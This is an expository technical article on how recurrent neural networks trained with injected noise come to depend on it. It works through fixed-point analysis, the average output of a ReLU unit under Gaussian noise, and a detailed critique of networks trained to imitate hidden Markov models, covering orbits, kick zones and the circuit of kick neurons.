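# How trained recurrent networks use injected noise, and how this is found in their weights and activity

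## Recurrent networks, injected noise and what it means to use it

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back into one another, so its present state depends on its past states. Engineers use such networks to model and predict sequences, and neuroscientists use them as simplified models of brain circuits. Researchers often add noise, in the form of random numbers, to the units at every time step, partly to imitate the variability of real neurons and partly because it can steady the training. Some trained networks work worse when the noise is removed. They settle into a single state and stay there, or their outputs end up at the wrong values. As Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) point out in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, a trained network should work as well or better without noise if the noise served only those two purposes. Explaining why some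 networks need it takes a few ideas from dynamical systems theory and one formula from probability.

### The recurrent update and its fixed points

At each time step the network holds one number per unit. The list of these numbers is the hidden state h(t), a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units. One step of the network computes

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

where x(t) is the input, W holds the recurrent weights, U holds the input weights, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. Most versions also add a constant, the bias, to each unit. The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. Two common choices for f are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the pre-activation if it is positive and zero if it is not. A further set of weights, the readout, turns h(t) into outputs. Many neuroscience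 models use a leaky form of the update, in which a unit keeps part of its old value. In most of Eckstein and Srinivasan's networks it keeps 80% and takes the other 20% from f.

With constant input and no noise, a fixed point is a hidden state that the update maps to itself. Whether the network stays near it depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix that gives the change in each unit at the next step per small change in each unit now. A small deviation d from the fixed point becomes roughly J d after one step and Jⁿ d after n steps. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, give the standard criterion that the fixed point is stable if the largest eigenvalue of J, in absolute value, is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. For example, the single-unit rule h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + 1 has its fixed point at 10, and a deviation of 1 shrinks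 to about 0.35 in ten steps. The rule h(t+1) = 1.1 h(t) − 1 has the same fixed point, but a deviation of 1 grows to about 2.6 in ten steps.

With ReLU units, the slope of f is 0 or 1, so the Jacobian is W with the rows of the silent units set to zero. Stability can therefore change abruptly when a unit crosses its threshold.

Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which rotate the hidden state around the fixed point. The state spirals inward if their absolute value is below 1 and outward if it is above 1. When it spirals outward, the nonlinearity eventually limits its growth, and the state may settle on a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby paths approach and that needs no noise to sustain it. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) found that the fixed points stayed stable during a long period of slow learning, until the largest eigenvalue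 passed 1 in absolute value and the networks began to oscillate under constant input.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) made fixed points a practical tool for analyzing trained networks. Their method searches for hidden states where the network's state changes very slowly or not at all, then computes the Jacobian at each one. In a network of 1,000 units that stored three binary memories, they found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of memories. They also found saddles between these points, which are fixed points with a single unstable direction. The network passed close to the saddles when an input pulse flipped a memory. In a network of 200 units that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each wave circled its own unstable fixed point. According to the review in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task can have very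 different weights but share this layout of fixed points.

Fixed-point analysis describes a network as it runs without noise, and treats noise as a mild disturbance. Sussillo and Barak remark that a noisy system will "dwell near" its stable fixed points. This is often a fair description, but if noise helps produce the behaviour one wants to explain, the analysis can miss that behaviour.

### A target that jumps at random

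A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a useful test case because randomness is part of what the network has to reproduce. An HMM jumps at random between discrete hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the visible outputs. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to imitate several HMMs. The simplest has two states, A and B, and three possible outputs. At each step it switches state with probability 0.05. Both states produce output 2 with probability 0.01; otherwise, A produces output 1 and B produces output 3. An observer sees long runs of 1s and long runs of 3s, with an occasional 2 that doesn't indicate which state produced it.

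The dwell time is the number of steps the process spends in a state on one visit. The chance that it is exactly k steps is 0.95ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.05, which gives an average of 20 steps, though about half of all visits end within 14. The chance of leaving does not depend on how long the process has already been in the state, so after 40 steps in state A, the chance of leaving at the next step is still 5%.

A noise-free network with constant input has trouble here because its current hidden state determines all its later states and outputs. It can settle at a fixed point, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically, and the first two give the wrong statistics.

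Adding randomness only when the output is chosen is also not enough. Suppose the hidden state stays at one fixed point and the readout gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. Over many steps, each output appears as often as it should. But each choice is independent of the previous one, so the output changes on about 51% of steps, compared with about 7% in the HMM. To produce long runs of 1s and 3s, the network needs an internal state that persists for many steps and then switches at an unpredictable moment.

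### Where the noise enters

Noise can enter a network at four places, which differ in how much control training has over it. In the table, z is a fresh random number for each unit, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s sets the size of the noise.

| Place | One step | What reaches the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Input | f(W h + U x), with x random | Noise that the units share, in amounts that depend on U |
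| Pre-activation | f(W h + U x + s z) | Separate noise for each unit, after f has acted on it |
| Post-activation | f(W h + U x) + s z | Separate noise for each unit, at full size |
| Choice of output | A random draw from the readout's probabilities | Nothing, unless the choice returns as input |

Torre and colleagues used the first and last of these, input noise and random sampling of the output. In the networks they analysed most closely, 150 units received 100 new Gaussian numbers through U at every step, and a random draw based on the readout selected one of the three outputs. For a single unit, input noise is equivalent to pre-activation noise whose standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the unit's squared input weights. Training can raise this standard deviation for some units and lower it for others, and two units with similar input weights receive similar noise.

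Eckstein and Srinivasan compared the two middle rows. The size of the noise in their networks is fixed, so training can only change how the rest of the network responds to it. With pre-activation noise, the outputs of ReLU units never go below zero, so a modeller can interpret them as firing rates. Post-activation noise can make those outputs negative.

Because f acts on pre-activation noise, it can also filter it. A tanh unit near the middle of its range passes on small fluctuations, while a saturated unit, with its output near −1 or 1, damps them. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) illustrates this for a simple recurrent network. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, measured the effect in networks without feedback that recognised handwritten digits. One of these, with 20 hidden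 units, was right about 94% of the time. When they added noise after the nonlinearity, accuracy held until the noise variance reached roughly 0.02 and fell to 31.6% at a variance of 2. Noise before the nonlinearity did consistently less harm. A disturbance that is harmless in a single pass through a network without feedback can build up in a recurrent network, where W feeds it back at the next step.

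The noise can be correlated from one step to the next, and it can be added only after training. Both were true in *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026), where the network received noise while it ran without input.

### How a rectifier turns noise into activity

Gaussian noise with a mean of zero does not change the average activity of a linear network. It can change the average activity of a ReLU unit, because the unit sets negative inputs to zero and lets positive ones through.

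Let the pre-activation be m + s z, where m is its average. The unit is active only when z is greater than −m/s. Write φ for the standard Gaussian density and Φ for the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a given value. The average output is the integral of (m + s z) φ(z) over all z above −m/s. The part with m gives m times the probability of being active, which is m Φ(m/s). The part with s uses the fact that the integral of z φ(z) from any point a upward is φ(a), which gives s φ(m/s). So

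average of ReLU(m + s z) = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s).

The same derivation appears in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025), and *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) traces the result in neural networks to Frey and Hinton (1999).

When we differentiate with respect to s, the two terms in m²/s² cancel, leaving φ(m/s). This derivative is always positive, so more noise always increases average activity. The derivative is very small when |m| is several times larger than s.

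| Average input m | Noise s | Output without noise | Average output with noise | Rate of change with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0004 | 0.004 |

A unit with an average input of −1 is silent without noise. With s = 1 its average output is 0.08, and doubling the noise raises that almost fivefold, to 0.40. The average output of a unit with an average input of 3 hardly changes. Noise therefore has little effect on a unit's average output unless its average input is within a couple of noise standard deviations of the threshold. A unit far below threshold stays silent, and for a unit far above it the upward and downward fluctuations cancel.

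The spread of the output changes too. *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026) derives the average of the squared output, (m² + s²) Φ(m/s) + m s φ(m/s), and subtracting the square of the average output gives the variance. With s = 1, the unit passes on about 34% of the noise variance at m = 0 and nearly all of it at m = 3. A unit at its threshold therefore has a less variable output, but its average output depends on the noise level.

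Feedback enlarges the shift. Without noise, a single ReLU unit that feeds half of its output back to itself and has no other input has a fixed point at 0. With s = 1, the formula alone gives an average of 0.40, but half of the output returns as input and raises the average to roughly 0.55, if one ignores the fluctuations in the returning signal. A noisy network has no fixed point in the strict sense. Eckstein and Srinivasan use the term for the average position of the hidden state around a stable point, and that average can move when the noise level changes.

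### Tolerating noise and depending on it

A network tolerates noise if it still does its task when noise is present. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks against Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018) gives an example with an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The LSTM read images of handwritten digits in 28 steps, with Gaussian noise added to its internal sums. After ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 12.5% as the noise rose from zero to its highest level. After training at that highest level, accuracy stayed above 98% at every noise level tested. The network trained with noise had learned to withstand it, but these figures don't suggest that it needed the noise.

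Noise can also regularise a network by steering its weights during training towards simpler or more robust solutions. The effect on the weights remains after the noise is removed. This is clearest in a linear network, where noise cannot shift the average output. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, studied a linear network that had to keep a slowly fading sum of its input. Without noise, a huge range of weights does this equally well. With noise, training favours weights that read more from the less noisy directions of the hidden state. If two directions carry the signal equally well and have noise variances of 1 and 4, their formula for the best readout gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the output has 36% less noise variance than with equal weights. Removing the noise after training eliminates the random error and leaves the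 average output unchanged, so the network performs better without it.

Dependence is a property of the trained network as it runs. To detect it, one freezes the weights, changes only the noise level, and checks whether performance drops as the noise falls towards zero. Comparing two networks with different training does not test for dependence, because their weights differ as well as their noise. In the LSTM experiments, for example, some networks trained and run with noise outperformed the ordinary network run without it, which is a sign of regularisation. The same noise can both steady training and become necessary to the finished network.

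Dependence on noise is more surprising in some tasks than in others. A network that imitates an HMM needs a source of unpredictable timing, so we expect it to need noise, and the open question is how it uses the noise. A network that computes the sine of a number has a single correct answer for each input, so a need for noise is much more surprising. We can infer little about the mechanism from a performance peak at a nonzero noise level alone. The random kicks may be moving the hidden state from one region to another, or the network may only need the extra average activity that noise produces in units near threshold.

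Researchers have proposed four explanations of what the noise does. In the first, noise accumulates until it pushes the hidden state out of one slow region and into the next, as Torre and colleagues found in their HMM-trained networks. In the second, noise makes the network sample from a probability distribution, visiting different states about as often as the distribution requires. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (2026) applies this idea to networks that track position and then run without input. In the third, the network has adapted to the noise during training by correcting for the average shift it causes, so the outputs are biased at any other noise level. In the fourth, the noise is replaceable because a chaotic network can generate fluctuations irregular enough to have the same effect.

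## Networks trained to imitate a hidden Markov model

The strongest evidence that noise can drive a network's switches between states comes from the networks that Torre and colleagues trained to imitate hidden Markov models (HMMs). These networks receive only random numbers as input and are trained to turn them into sequences with the same statistics as the HMM's outputs. This task differs from the one in *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models*, where recurrent networks receive an HMM's outputs and infer the HMM's current state.

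### Why one fixed point per state seemed likely

Trained recurrent networks often store separate states as separate stable fixed points, as Sussillo and Barak's memory network does. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) describes a network that compares two cues separated by a delay. After the first cue, the hidden state settles near one of two stable fixed points. The second cue drives it into the basin of another, the region from which activity flows to that point. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), a pulse of 100 steps selects one of four coexisting rhythms, each a stable or at least long-lived pattern of activity. The selected rhythm then continues for several thousand steps without input.

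Torre and colleagues did not find the arrangement they expected in networks that imitate an HMM. By analogy, they expected one stable fixed point for each HMM state, with noise occasionally pushing the network's hidden state from one fixed point to another.

### From random numbers to a sequence of outputs

Each step of their network computes

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + U x(t)), y(t) = A h(t)

where x(t) is a fresh list of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The readout A produces three numbers, the logits, one for each possible output. Training adjusts W, U and A, and the hidden state starts at zero. The researchers tried 50, 150 and 200 units and 1, 10, 100 and 200 noise inputs.

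The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the three. The network then has to pick one output at random, which creates a problem for training. A tiny change in a logit usually leaves the pick unchanged, so the pick gives no gradient to follow. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offer a way around this. For each output, one draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and adds g = −log(−log u) to the logit. Choosing the output with the largest total gives exactly the softmax probabilities. To obtain a gradient, one replaces the choice of the largest with a second softmax:

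sampleᵢ = exp((yᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((yⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The result is three positive numbers that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how close they come to a definite choice. With two equally likely outputs, for example, one receives more than 0.9 in 89% of draws at τ = 0.1, but in 20% at τ = 1. Lower temperatures bring samples closer to a definite choice but make the gradients noisier, so Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Torre and colleagues kept it at 1 throughout.

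The Gumbel numbers are a second source of randomness, separate from the injected noise. In the two-state HMM, output 2 appears on 1% of steps in either state. A constant low logit for output 2 is enough to reproduce this, without any special event in the network's hidden state. But the Gumbel numbers are never fed back into the network, so they cannot produce the long runs.

The equations contain no bias, so without injected noise a hidden state that starts at zero stays at zero. All three logits are then zero, and the Gumbel step picks each output with probability 1/3. The long runs and their unpredictable ends therefore depend on the injected noise, though the Gumbel step can produce the occasional odd output within a run.

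### A loss that compares distributions

Training needs a measure of how far the network's sequences are from the HMM's. Comparing each generated sequence with the target sequence in the same position would be meaningless, because the noise behind the generated sequence is unrelated to that target. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Trial matching*, where they fitted a network of spiking units to recordings from mice. They paired each generated trial with a recorded one, choosing the pairing that minimized the total squared difference. They also tested the method on artificial data in which one brain area responded in some trials and stayed quiet in others. The networks trained with this pairing reproduced both kinds of trial, but a network trained without it did not.

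Torre and colleagues' loss, the Sinkhorn divergence, is a smoothed version of such a pairing. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi, 2017) shows how to train a network with it. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of sequences from the network and a batch from the HMM. Torre and colleagues used batches of 4,096. A sequence of 100 outputs, with three numbers for each, is a point with 300 coordinates.
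2. Compute the cost Cᵢⱼ, the distance between generated sequence i and target sequence j, for every pair.
3. Turn each cost into a weight Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), so that close pairs get large weights. The constant ε sets the amount of smoothing.
4. Rescale the rows and columns of K in turn until every sequence in a batch has the same total weight. The rescaled weight Pᵢⱼ is the degree to which the two sequences are matched.
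5. Add up Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ over all pairs to get the average cost of the matching. Subtract half of the same quantity for the generated batch matched with itself, and half for the target batch matched with itself.
6. Calculate how the result depends on W, U and A, and adjust them to reduce it.

The subtraction in step 5 corrects a bias that the smoothing introduces. Suppose there are two targets, at 0 and 1 on a line, the cost is the squared distance, and ε = 1. If the network reproduces both targets exactly, the smoothed matching still gives 27% of the weight to the wrong pairs, so the average cost is 0.27. If the network puts both of its samples at 0.5, the average cost is 0.25. Without the correction, the loss would therefore favour two identical samples halfway between the targets. For the two-state HMM, that would be a sequence with an equal mix of outputs 1 and 3 at every step. With the correction,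 the loss is 0 for the exact copy and 0.12 for the halfway solution.

Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, study a version of the Sinkhorn divergence that also includes the smoothing penalty in each term. They prove that, for costs including the ordinary and the squared distance, it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The proof applies to the full distributions, but training compares only finite batches. Even two batches from the same HMM differ, because there are far more possible sequences than a batch can hold.

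### The target HMMs and how well the networks matched them

Most of the targets were linear chains of two to five states. At each step, a chain stays in its current state or moves to a neighbouring one. Torre and colleagues set the probability of moving to a given neighbour to q = 0.05^(1/(M−1)), where M is the number of states, so the chance of going from one end to the other in M − 1 steps is always 5%. The first state produces output 1 with probability 0.99, and the last produces output 3 with probability 0.99. Across the states between them, the probabilities of outputs 1 and 3 change in equal steps. The probability of output 2 is 0.01 in every state.

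| States in the chain | Chance q of moving to a given neighbour | Average visit to an end state | Average visit to a middle state | Length of training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 20 steps | none | 100 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 40 |

The researchers added two other HMMs. The first has three states, each of which favours a different output and can lead to either of the other states. The second has four states in a ring, with moves in both directions. Each state has a dominant and a weaker output, and neighbouring states share one output.

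The four chains, three network sizes and four numbers of noise inputs make 48 settings. Three random seeds for each setting give 144 networks, and three seeds for each of the other two HMMs add six more. Each network trained on 30,000 sequences, usually for fewer than 1,000 passes through the data. Training converged less reliably as the number of HMM states grew, which is why the sequences for the larger HMMs are shorter. Torre and colleagues kept only the seeds that converged, so their findings cover only successful networks and don't show how often training succeeds.

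They compared the networks with the HMMs on four measures:

- the distance between generated and target sequences after Sinkhorn matching, with batches of 5,000 sequences;
- the table of how often each output follows each other output;
- the overall frequency of each output;
- the volatility, which is the share of steps on which the output changes.

As the number of noise inputs rose, the matched distance for the chains fell towards the distance between two batches from the same HMM. With 100 or more noise inputs, the tables of successive outputs matched almost perfectly. Using more than 150 units made little difference. Most networks also matched the overall output frequencies closely, and the networks for the three-state and ring HMMs did about as well as those for the chains. Extra noise inputs may help because a single input gives every unit the same random number, multiplied by that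 unit's weight, so the noise can push the hidden state only back and forth along one line.

Three of these measures overlap, because in a long sequence the table of successive outputs largely determines both the output frequencies and the volatility. None of the three captures when the switches happen, so a process that switched exactly every 20 steps would have the same table as the two-state HMM, which switches at random. Only the matched distance compares whole sequences, so the dwell times need to be checked separately.

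### One fixed point without noise, orbits with it

Torre and colleagues started the trained networks from random hidden states and ran them without input. In every network they analysed, activity converged to a single fixed point, with no sign of separate fixed points for the HMM states.

With noise, the hidden state moves around a closed loop, always the same way around. The researchers saw this by projecting the hidden states onto the two directions in which they vary most. The noise pushes activity outward and the recurrent weights pull it back. In the network for the two-state HMM, the hidden state moves slowly through two regions of the loop, one where output 1 is most likely and one where output 3 is, and quickly between them.

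The networks trained on the other two HMMs have several linked loops. The network for the fully connected HMM has three slow regions, with a separate loop for each pair. These loops become visible when only the activity belonging to one pair of regions is projected again. The network for the ring also has loops that join pairs of slow regions.

The networks trained on longer chains, with three, four and five states, kept the same loop with two slow regions, but the angle of the readout changed. A logit depends on how far the hidden state lies along that output's readout direction. The further this direction tilts out of the plane of the loop, the less a trip around the loop changes the logit, and the less lopsided the output probabilities become. Averaged over three networks per chain, the readout directions tilted further out of the plane as the number of states grew.

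Torre and colleagues interpret the tilt as a way to represent finer gradations without extra slow regions. Such regions would also be of little use for these chains. In the five-state chain, an average visit to a middle state lasts 1.1 steps, so a region where the hidden state lingers would model it poorly. A chain with long-lived middle states would be a harder test of whether networks tilt the readout instead of adding slow regions.

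### What follows from the missing bias

Part of the result follows from the equations alone. In a ReLU network with no bias and no input, multiplying the hidden state by a positive number multiplies the next hidden state by the same number. If a nonzero hidden state were a fixed point, every positive multiple of it would be one too, so the network cannot have several isolated fixed points. For the same reason, it cannot have a limit cycle of a definite size. Activity must fade to zero or grow without limit, unless the weights are balanced precisely enough to keep it at whatever size it started. If the trained networks have no bias, as the equations and the list of trained weights indicate, then any network with stable activity had to return to a single fixed point when the noise stopped.

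The run without input therefore cannot rule out a landscape with several wells in the noisy network. Noise raises the average activity of ReLU units near their threshold, which acts much like a bias. The average dynamics could then have several stable points that disappear when the noise is removed. The one-way motion around the loop is better evidence against a simple set of wells, because the network's lack of a bias doesn't force this motion.

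By the same scaling property, if the hidden state starts at zero, doubling every random number doubles every later hidden state. The orbit should therefore keep its shape and double in radius, and the same logit should be largest at each step. Torre and colleagues ran the networks with noise variances from 0.1 to 4 and found that the orbits did keep their shape. They describe the radius as growing linearly with the variance, but according to the equations it should grow linearly with the standard deviation, so raising the variance from 1 to 4 should double the radius rather than quadruple it. The networks may contain biases that the equations leave out, or the growth may only look linear in the variance over this range.

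A separate calculation by Torre and colleagues does not settle the matter. They expanded the effect of the noise in powers of its size. The first-order term averages to zero, so they used the second-order term, which grows with the variance. That term needs the second derivative of the nonlinear function, which ReLU lacks at its threshold, so they substituted the squared first-order response of the units whose pre-activation was below zero. Squaring makes the result proportional to the variance by construction. But the formula in the previous section makes the average output proportional to the standard deviation for a unit whose average input is exactly at the threshold.

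Without biases, the noise level would also control how sharply the output probabilities differ. If the logits give odds of 99 to 1 for output 1 over output 3, halving the noise halves the logits and cuts the odds to about 10 to 1. Leaving output 2 aside, the unlikely output would then appear on about 9% of steps instead of 1%, even if the hidden state switched at the same moments. A network can therefore perform worse at low noise without missing any switches.

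### How the orbits appear during training

Early in training, the networks had a single fixed point even with noise. They then went through a short unstable period, after which the orbits appeared. Around the same time, the Jacobian's shares of unstable eigenvalues and of complex eigenvalues, which are associated with rotation, both rose sharply. The rate of switching between the slow regions then stabilized.

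The loss fell in two stages, and the second fall coincided with the unstable period. Torre and colleagues call this two-stage fall double descent and report it for all six networks in their main analyses, all of which converged within 500 passes through the data. In the first stage, the networks may have learned how often each output occurs, which does not require switching. In the second, they may have learned the runs. The loss on new sequences stayed close to the loss on the training sequences, so overfitting does not explain the pattern.

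Earlier theory gives a reason to expect such abrupt changes. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) studied bifurcations, which are qualitative changes in a network's dynamics as its weights change. They proved that certain bifurcations in a class of ReLU-based networks make the gradient of the loss tend towards infinity or zero, and they linked this to sudden jumps in the loss. In the HMM-trained networks, the evidence linking the instability to the second fall is that they occur at the same time. Torre and colleagues did not test whether the second fall would still occur if the instability were blocked.

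A ReLU network with unstable eigenvalues can still settle to the fixed point when the noise stops, because its Jacobian depends on which units are active. Noise can carry the hidden state into regions where the active units amplify small deviations.

### Clusters, kick zones and transitions

Without noise, the network settles at the fixed point, so the Jacobian there provides little information about the orbit. Torre and colleagues instead measured three things at each of many places along the orbit.

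They first measured the residency time, which is the average number of steps until a different logit became the largest, by running the network many times with noise from the chosen hidden state. They also counted how often the largest logit switched between rising and falling before that happened. A low count suggests directed movement rather than wandering. Finally, they used the eigenvalues of the local Jacobian to count the unstable directions.

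| Region | Residency time | Reversals of the largest logit | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Above 8 steps | 5 to 20 | Almost entirely stable |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 steps | About 2 to 4 | A few unstable directions |
| Transition | Below 2 steps | Fewer than 1 | Directed flow to the next cluster |

The hidden state spends most of its time in a cluster, where small deviations shrink. The noise makes it drift until it reaches the kick zone at the cluster's edge. There, deviations grow along a few directions, and the hidden state can leave along the transition or fall back into the cluster. The researchers found the same three regions in the networks for all six HMMs.

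The reversal counts are limited evidence of wandering, because a longer stay leaves more time for reversals. If the logit reversed at random on half of all steps, a stay of 8 steps would contain about 4 reversals and a stay of 20 steps about 10, roughly as in the table. A count per step would distinguish wandering from directed movement more clearly. The unstable directions are more informative, since they are calculated from the weights and the set of active units. They were most common at intermediate residency times and scarce in the clusters.

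Torre and colleagues' description of their stability analysis likely contains a misprint. They convert each eigenvalue λ to (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) and treat a positive real part as unstable, but this formula gives stable eigenvalues a positive real part. Every silent unit contributes an eigenvalue of 0, which the formula turns into 1, so the analysis as printed would count dozens of unstable directions in most places. The reported numbers are small, which suggests that the error is only in the printed formula. Counting the eigenvalues with absolute value above 1 avoids the problem.

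In the two-state HMM, the expected wait until the next switch is 20 steps however long the model has been in its current state, but in the network it depends on the hidden state's position and drops to a few steps once the hidden state reaches the kick zone. The network's overall dwell times could still resemble the HMM's if the hidden state reached the kick zone at suitably random times.

### Rerunning the network with different noise

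To find out where the noise matters, Torre and colleagues picked one hidden state in a cluster and another in a transition. They ran the network 30 times from each state under each of three conditions. In the first, all runs received the same noise and so had to follow the same path. In the second, they partly resampled the noise, with a mixing factor of 0.5. In the third, every run had fresh noise.

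Runs that began in a transition stayed close together in all three conditions and went on to the next cluster. Runs that began in a cluster spread apart, and spread further with completely fresh noise than with partly resampled noise. Some crossed the kick zone, while others turned back. The results were the same whether spread was measured by the total variance across runs at each step or by the average distance of the runs from their mean path, and they held for networks trained on chains of two to five states.

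This test is more direct than the run without input, because the network keeps the noise level it had in training and only the particular random numbers change. Runs from the same cluster leave at different times when they receive different noise, which wouldn't happen if the switches followed a fixed internal schedule. The random numbers therefore help determine when the hidden state leaves a cluster, but they have little effect on a transition already under way. In the network for the two-state HMM, leaving a cluster depends on six kick neurons, which are close to their ReLU threshold when the hidden state is in a kick zone.

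## The circuit behind the switching: noise-integrating populations and kick neurons

Torre and colleagues traced the circuit in the network for the two-state HMM. They looked for units that change their activity at a switch, calculated how the noise affects them, and examined the connections between them. Finally, they disabled parts of the circuit to see whether the switching stopped.

### Units that cross their threshold at a switch

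The two clusters, A and B, are named after the HMM states they represent. Mapping the pre-activations of single units onto the network's path around the orbit shows that one triplet of units has strongly negative pre-activations in A, so these units are silent there. In the kick zone at the edge of A, their pre-activations rise to near zero, and a small push can turn the units on. The pre-activations become positive during the transition to B and stay positive there. A second triplet follows the same pattern from B to A.

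The kick neurons are therefore active for much longer than a kick. Each triplet stays on in the cluster it leads to, so its activity also helps distinguish that cluster from the other. The paper's main text describes the pre-activations only as strongly negative within clusters, but the maps in its appendix show that each triplet's pre-activations are strongly negative in only one of the two clusters.

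This pattern makes the six units plausible triggers, but it is only a correlation. Any unit that is off in A and on in B has to cross its threshold somewhere in between, and in a network of 150 units several may do so near the kick zone. Torre and colleagues give no numerical rule for picking out the six, but they have a second reason for choosing them, based on a calculation of how the noise variance affects each unit.

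### How noise that averages to zero can shift activity

The calculation follows the pre-activations v instead of the hidden state:

v(t+1) = W f(v(t)) + U x(t)

Let d be the difference between a noisy run and a run without noise. For small d, one can approximate f by its slope f′ and its curvature f″ at the noise-free pre-activation:

f(v + d) ≈ f(v) + f′ d + ½ f″ d²

Now split d into a part d₁ that grows in proportion to the noise and a part d₂ that grows with its square. Collecting the terms of each kind gives

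d₁(t+1) = W f′ d₁(t) + U x(t)

d₂(t+1) = W (f′ d₂(t) + ½ f″ d₁(t)²)

The random numbers x average to zero, so d₁ does too. The second equation contains the square of d₁, which is never negative and so cannot cancel out. This term shifts the average activity where f is curved.

Torre and colleagues conclude from this that the network must rely on the higher-order terms. That is right for the average over many runs, but not necessarily for the timing of a single switch. In any one run d₁ is not zero, and it may carry a kick neuron over its threshold. In a run with the opposite random numbers, d₁ pushes the same neuron further below threshold, and it stays silent. The two values of d₁ cancel in the average, even though only one of the runs switches. So d₂ shows where noise changes the average activity, but not which random push starts a switch.

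The approach comes from *Understanding Recurrent Neural Networks Using Nonequilibrium Response Theory* (Lim, 2020). Lim treats a weak input signal as the small disturbance and the noise as part of the undisturbed system, whereas Torre and colleagues treat the noise as the disturbance. Lim's proofs also assume that f is bounded, as tanh is, so they do not apply to these networks, whose ReLU has no upper bound.

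### A substitute for the missing curvature

Because ReLU has no second derivative at its threshold, Torre and colleagues replaced f″ with a mask that is 1 for a unit with a negative pre-activation and 0 otherwise. They then computed d₂ over 10 steps and averaged it over 100 trajectories.

*Price's theorem* gives an exact treatment by relating changes in the average of a function of Gaussian noise to the function's derivatives. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) lists several versions of the theorem and notes that a limiting procedure extends them to ReLU. For one unit with activation function f, the rate of change of the average output with respect to the noise variance is half the average of f″. For ReLU, f″ becomes a spike of area 1 at the threshold in the limit, so its average is the probability density of the pre-activation at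 zero.

The table compares the exact rise in a unit's average output with the substitute ½ d₁², for noise with a standard deviation of 1. The paper doesn't make clear whether the mask depends on the pre-activation with or without noise, so the table includes both versions.

| Average input | Exact rise in output | Substitute, mask without noise | Substitute, mask with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0004 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
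| −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.01 |

In both versions, a unit far below its threshold, where noise hardly affects its output, scores at least as high as a unit very close to threshold. This is a serious problem for identifying kick neurons, which spend much of their time far below threshold. A high score could reflect those long silent periods rather than the moments in the kick zone.

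The derivation has two further problems. It expands around the state where the noise-free network settles. If the network has no biases, this state has no activity and every pre-activation is exactly zero, so by the paper's definitions the slopes, the mask and d₂ are all zero. The reported values must therefore come from slopes and masks measured during noisy runs, or from a network with biases. The printed solution for d₂ also omits the multiplication by W in the equation for d₂. With W, a large value means that a unit receives a shifted input from other units, but without it, the unit's own fluctuations may be enough to produce a large value.

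Torre and colleagues call the kick neurons the dominant components of d₂ in the main text, but in the appendix they say only that these neurons are among the top components. The researchers also find that, in the networks for all six HMMs, d₂ becomes large during training at about the time the orbits appear. Given the substitute, these findings are a reason to look more closely at the six units, but weak evidence that those units trigger the switches.

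### The weights between the units

The recurrent weights provide better evidence, because they don't depend on the approximation. The three kick neurons in a triplet excite one another and inhibit the three in the opposing triplet. Torre and colleagues also found two larger groups, which they describe as comprising about 70 units, and called them noise-integrating populations. The signs of the weights form a simple pattern:

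| From | To its own population | To the other population | To its own triplet | To the other triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-integrating population | Excites | Inhibits | Excites | Inhibits |
| Kick triplet | Not reported | Not reported | Excites | Inhibits |

A similar division appears in networks that add up random inputs. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fanthomme and Monasson (2020) trained ReLU networks of 1,000 units to keep a slowly fading sum of Gaussian numbers. A ReLU unit cannot have negative activity, so the networks represented positive sums with one population and negative sums with another. About 5% of the units belonged to neither population.

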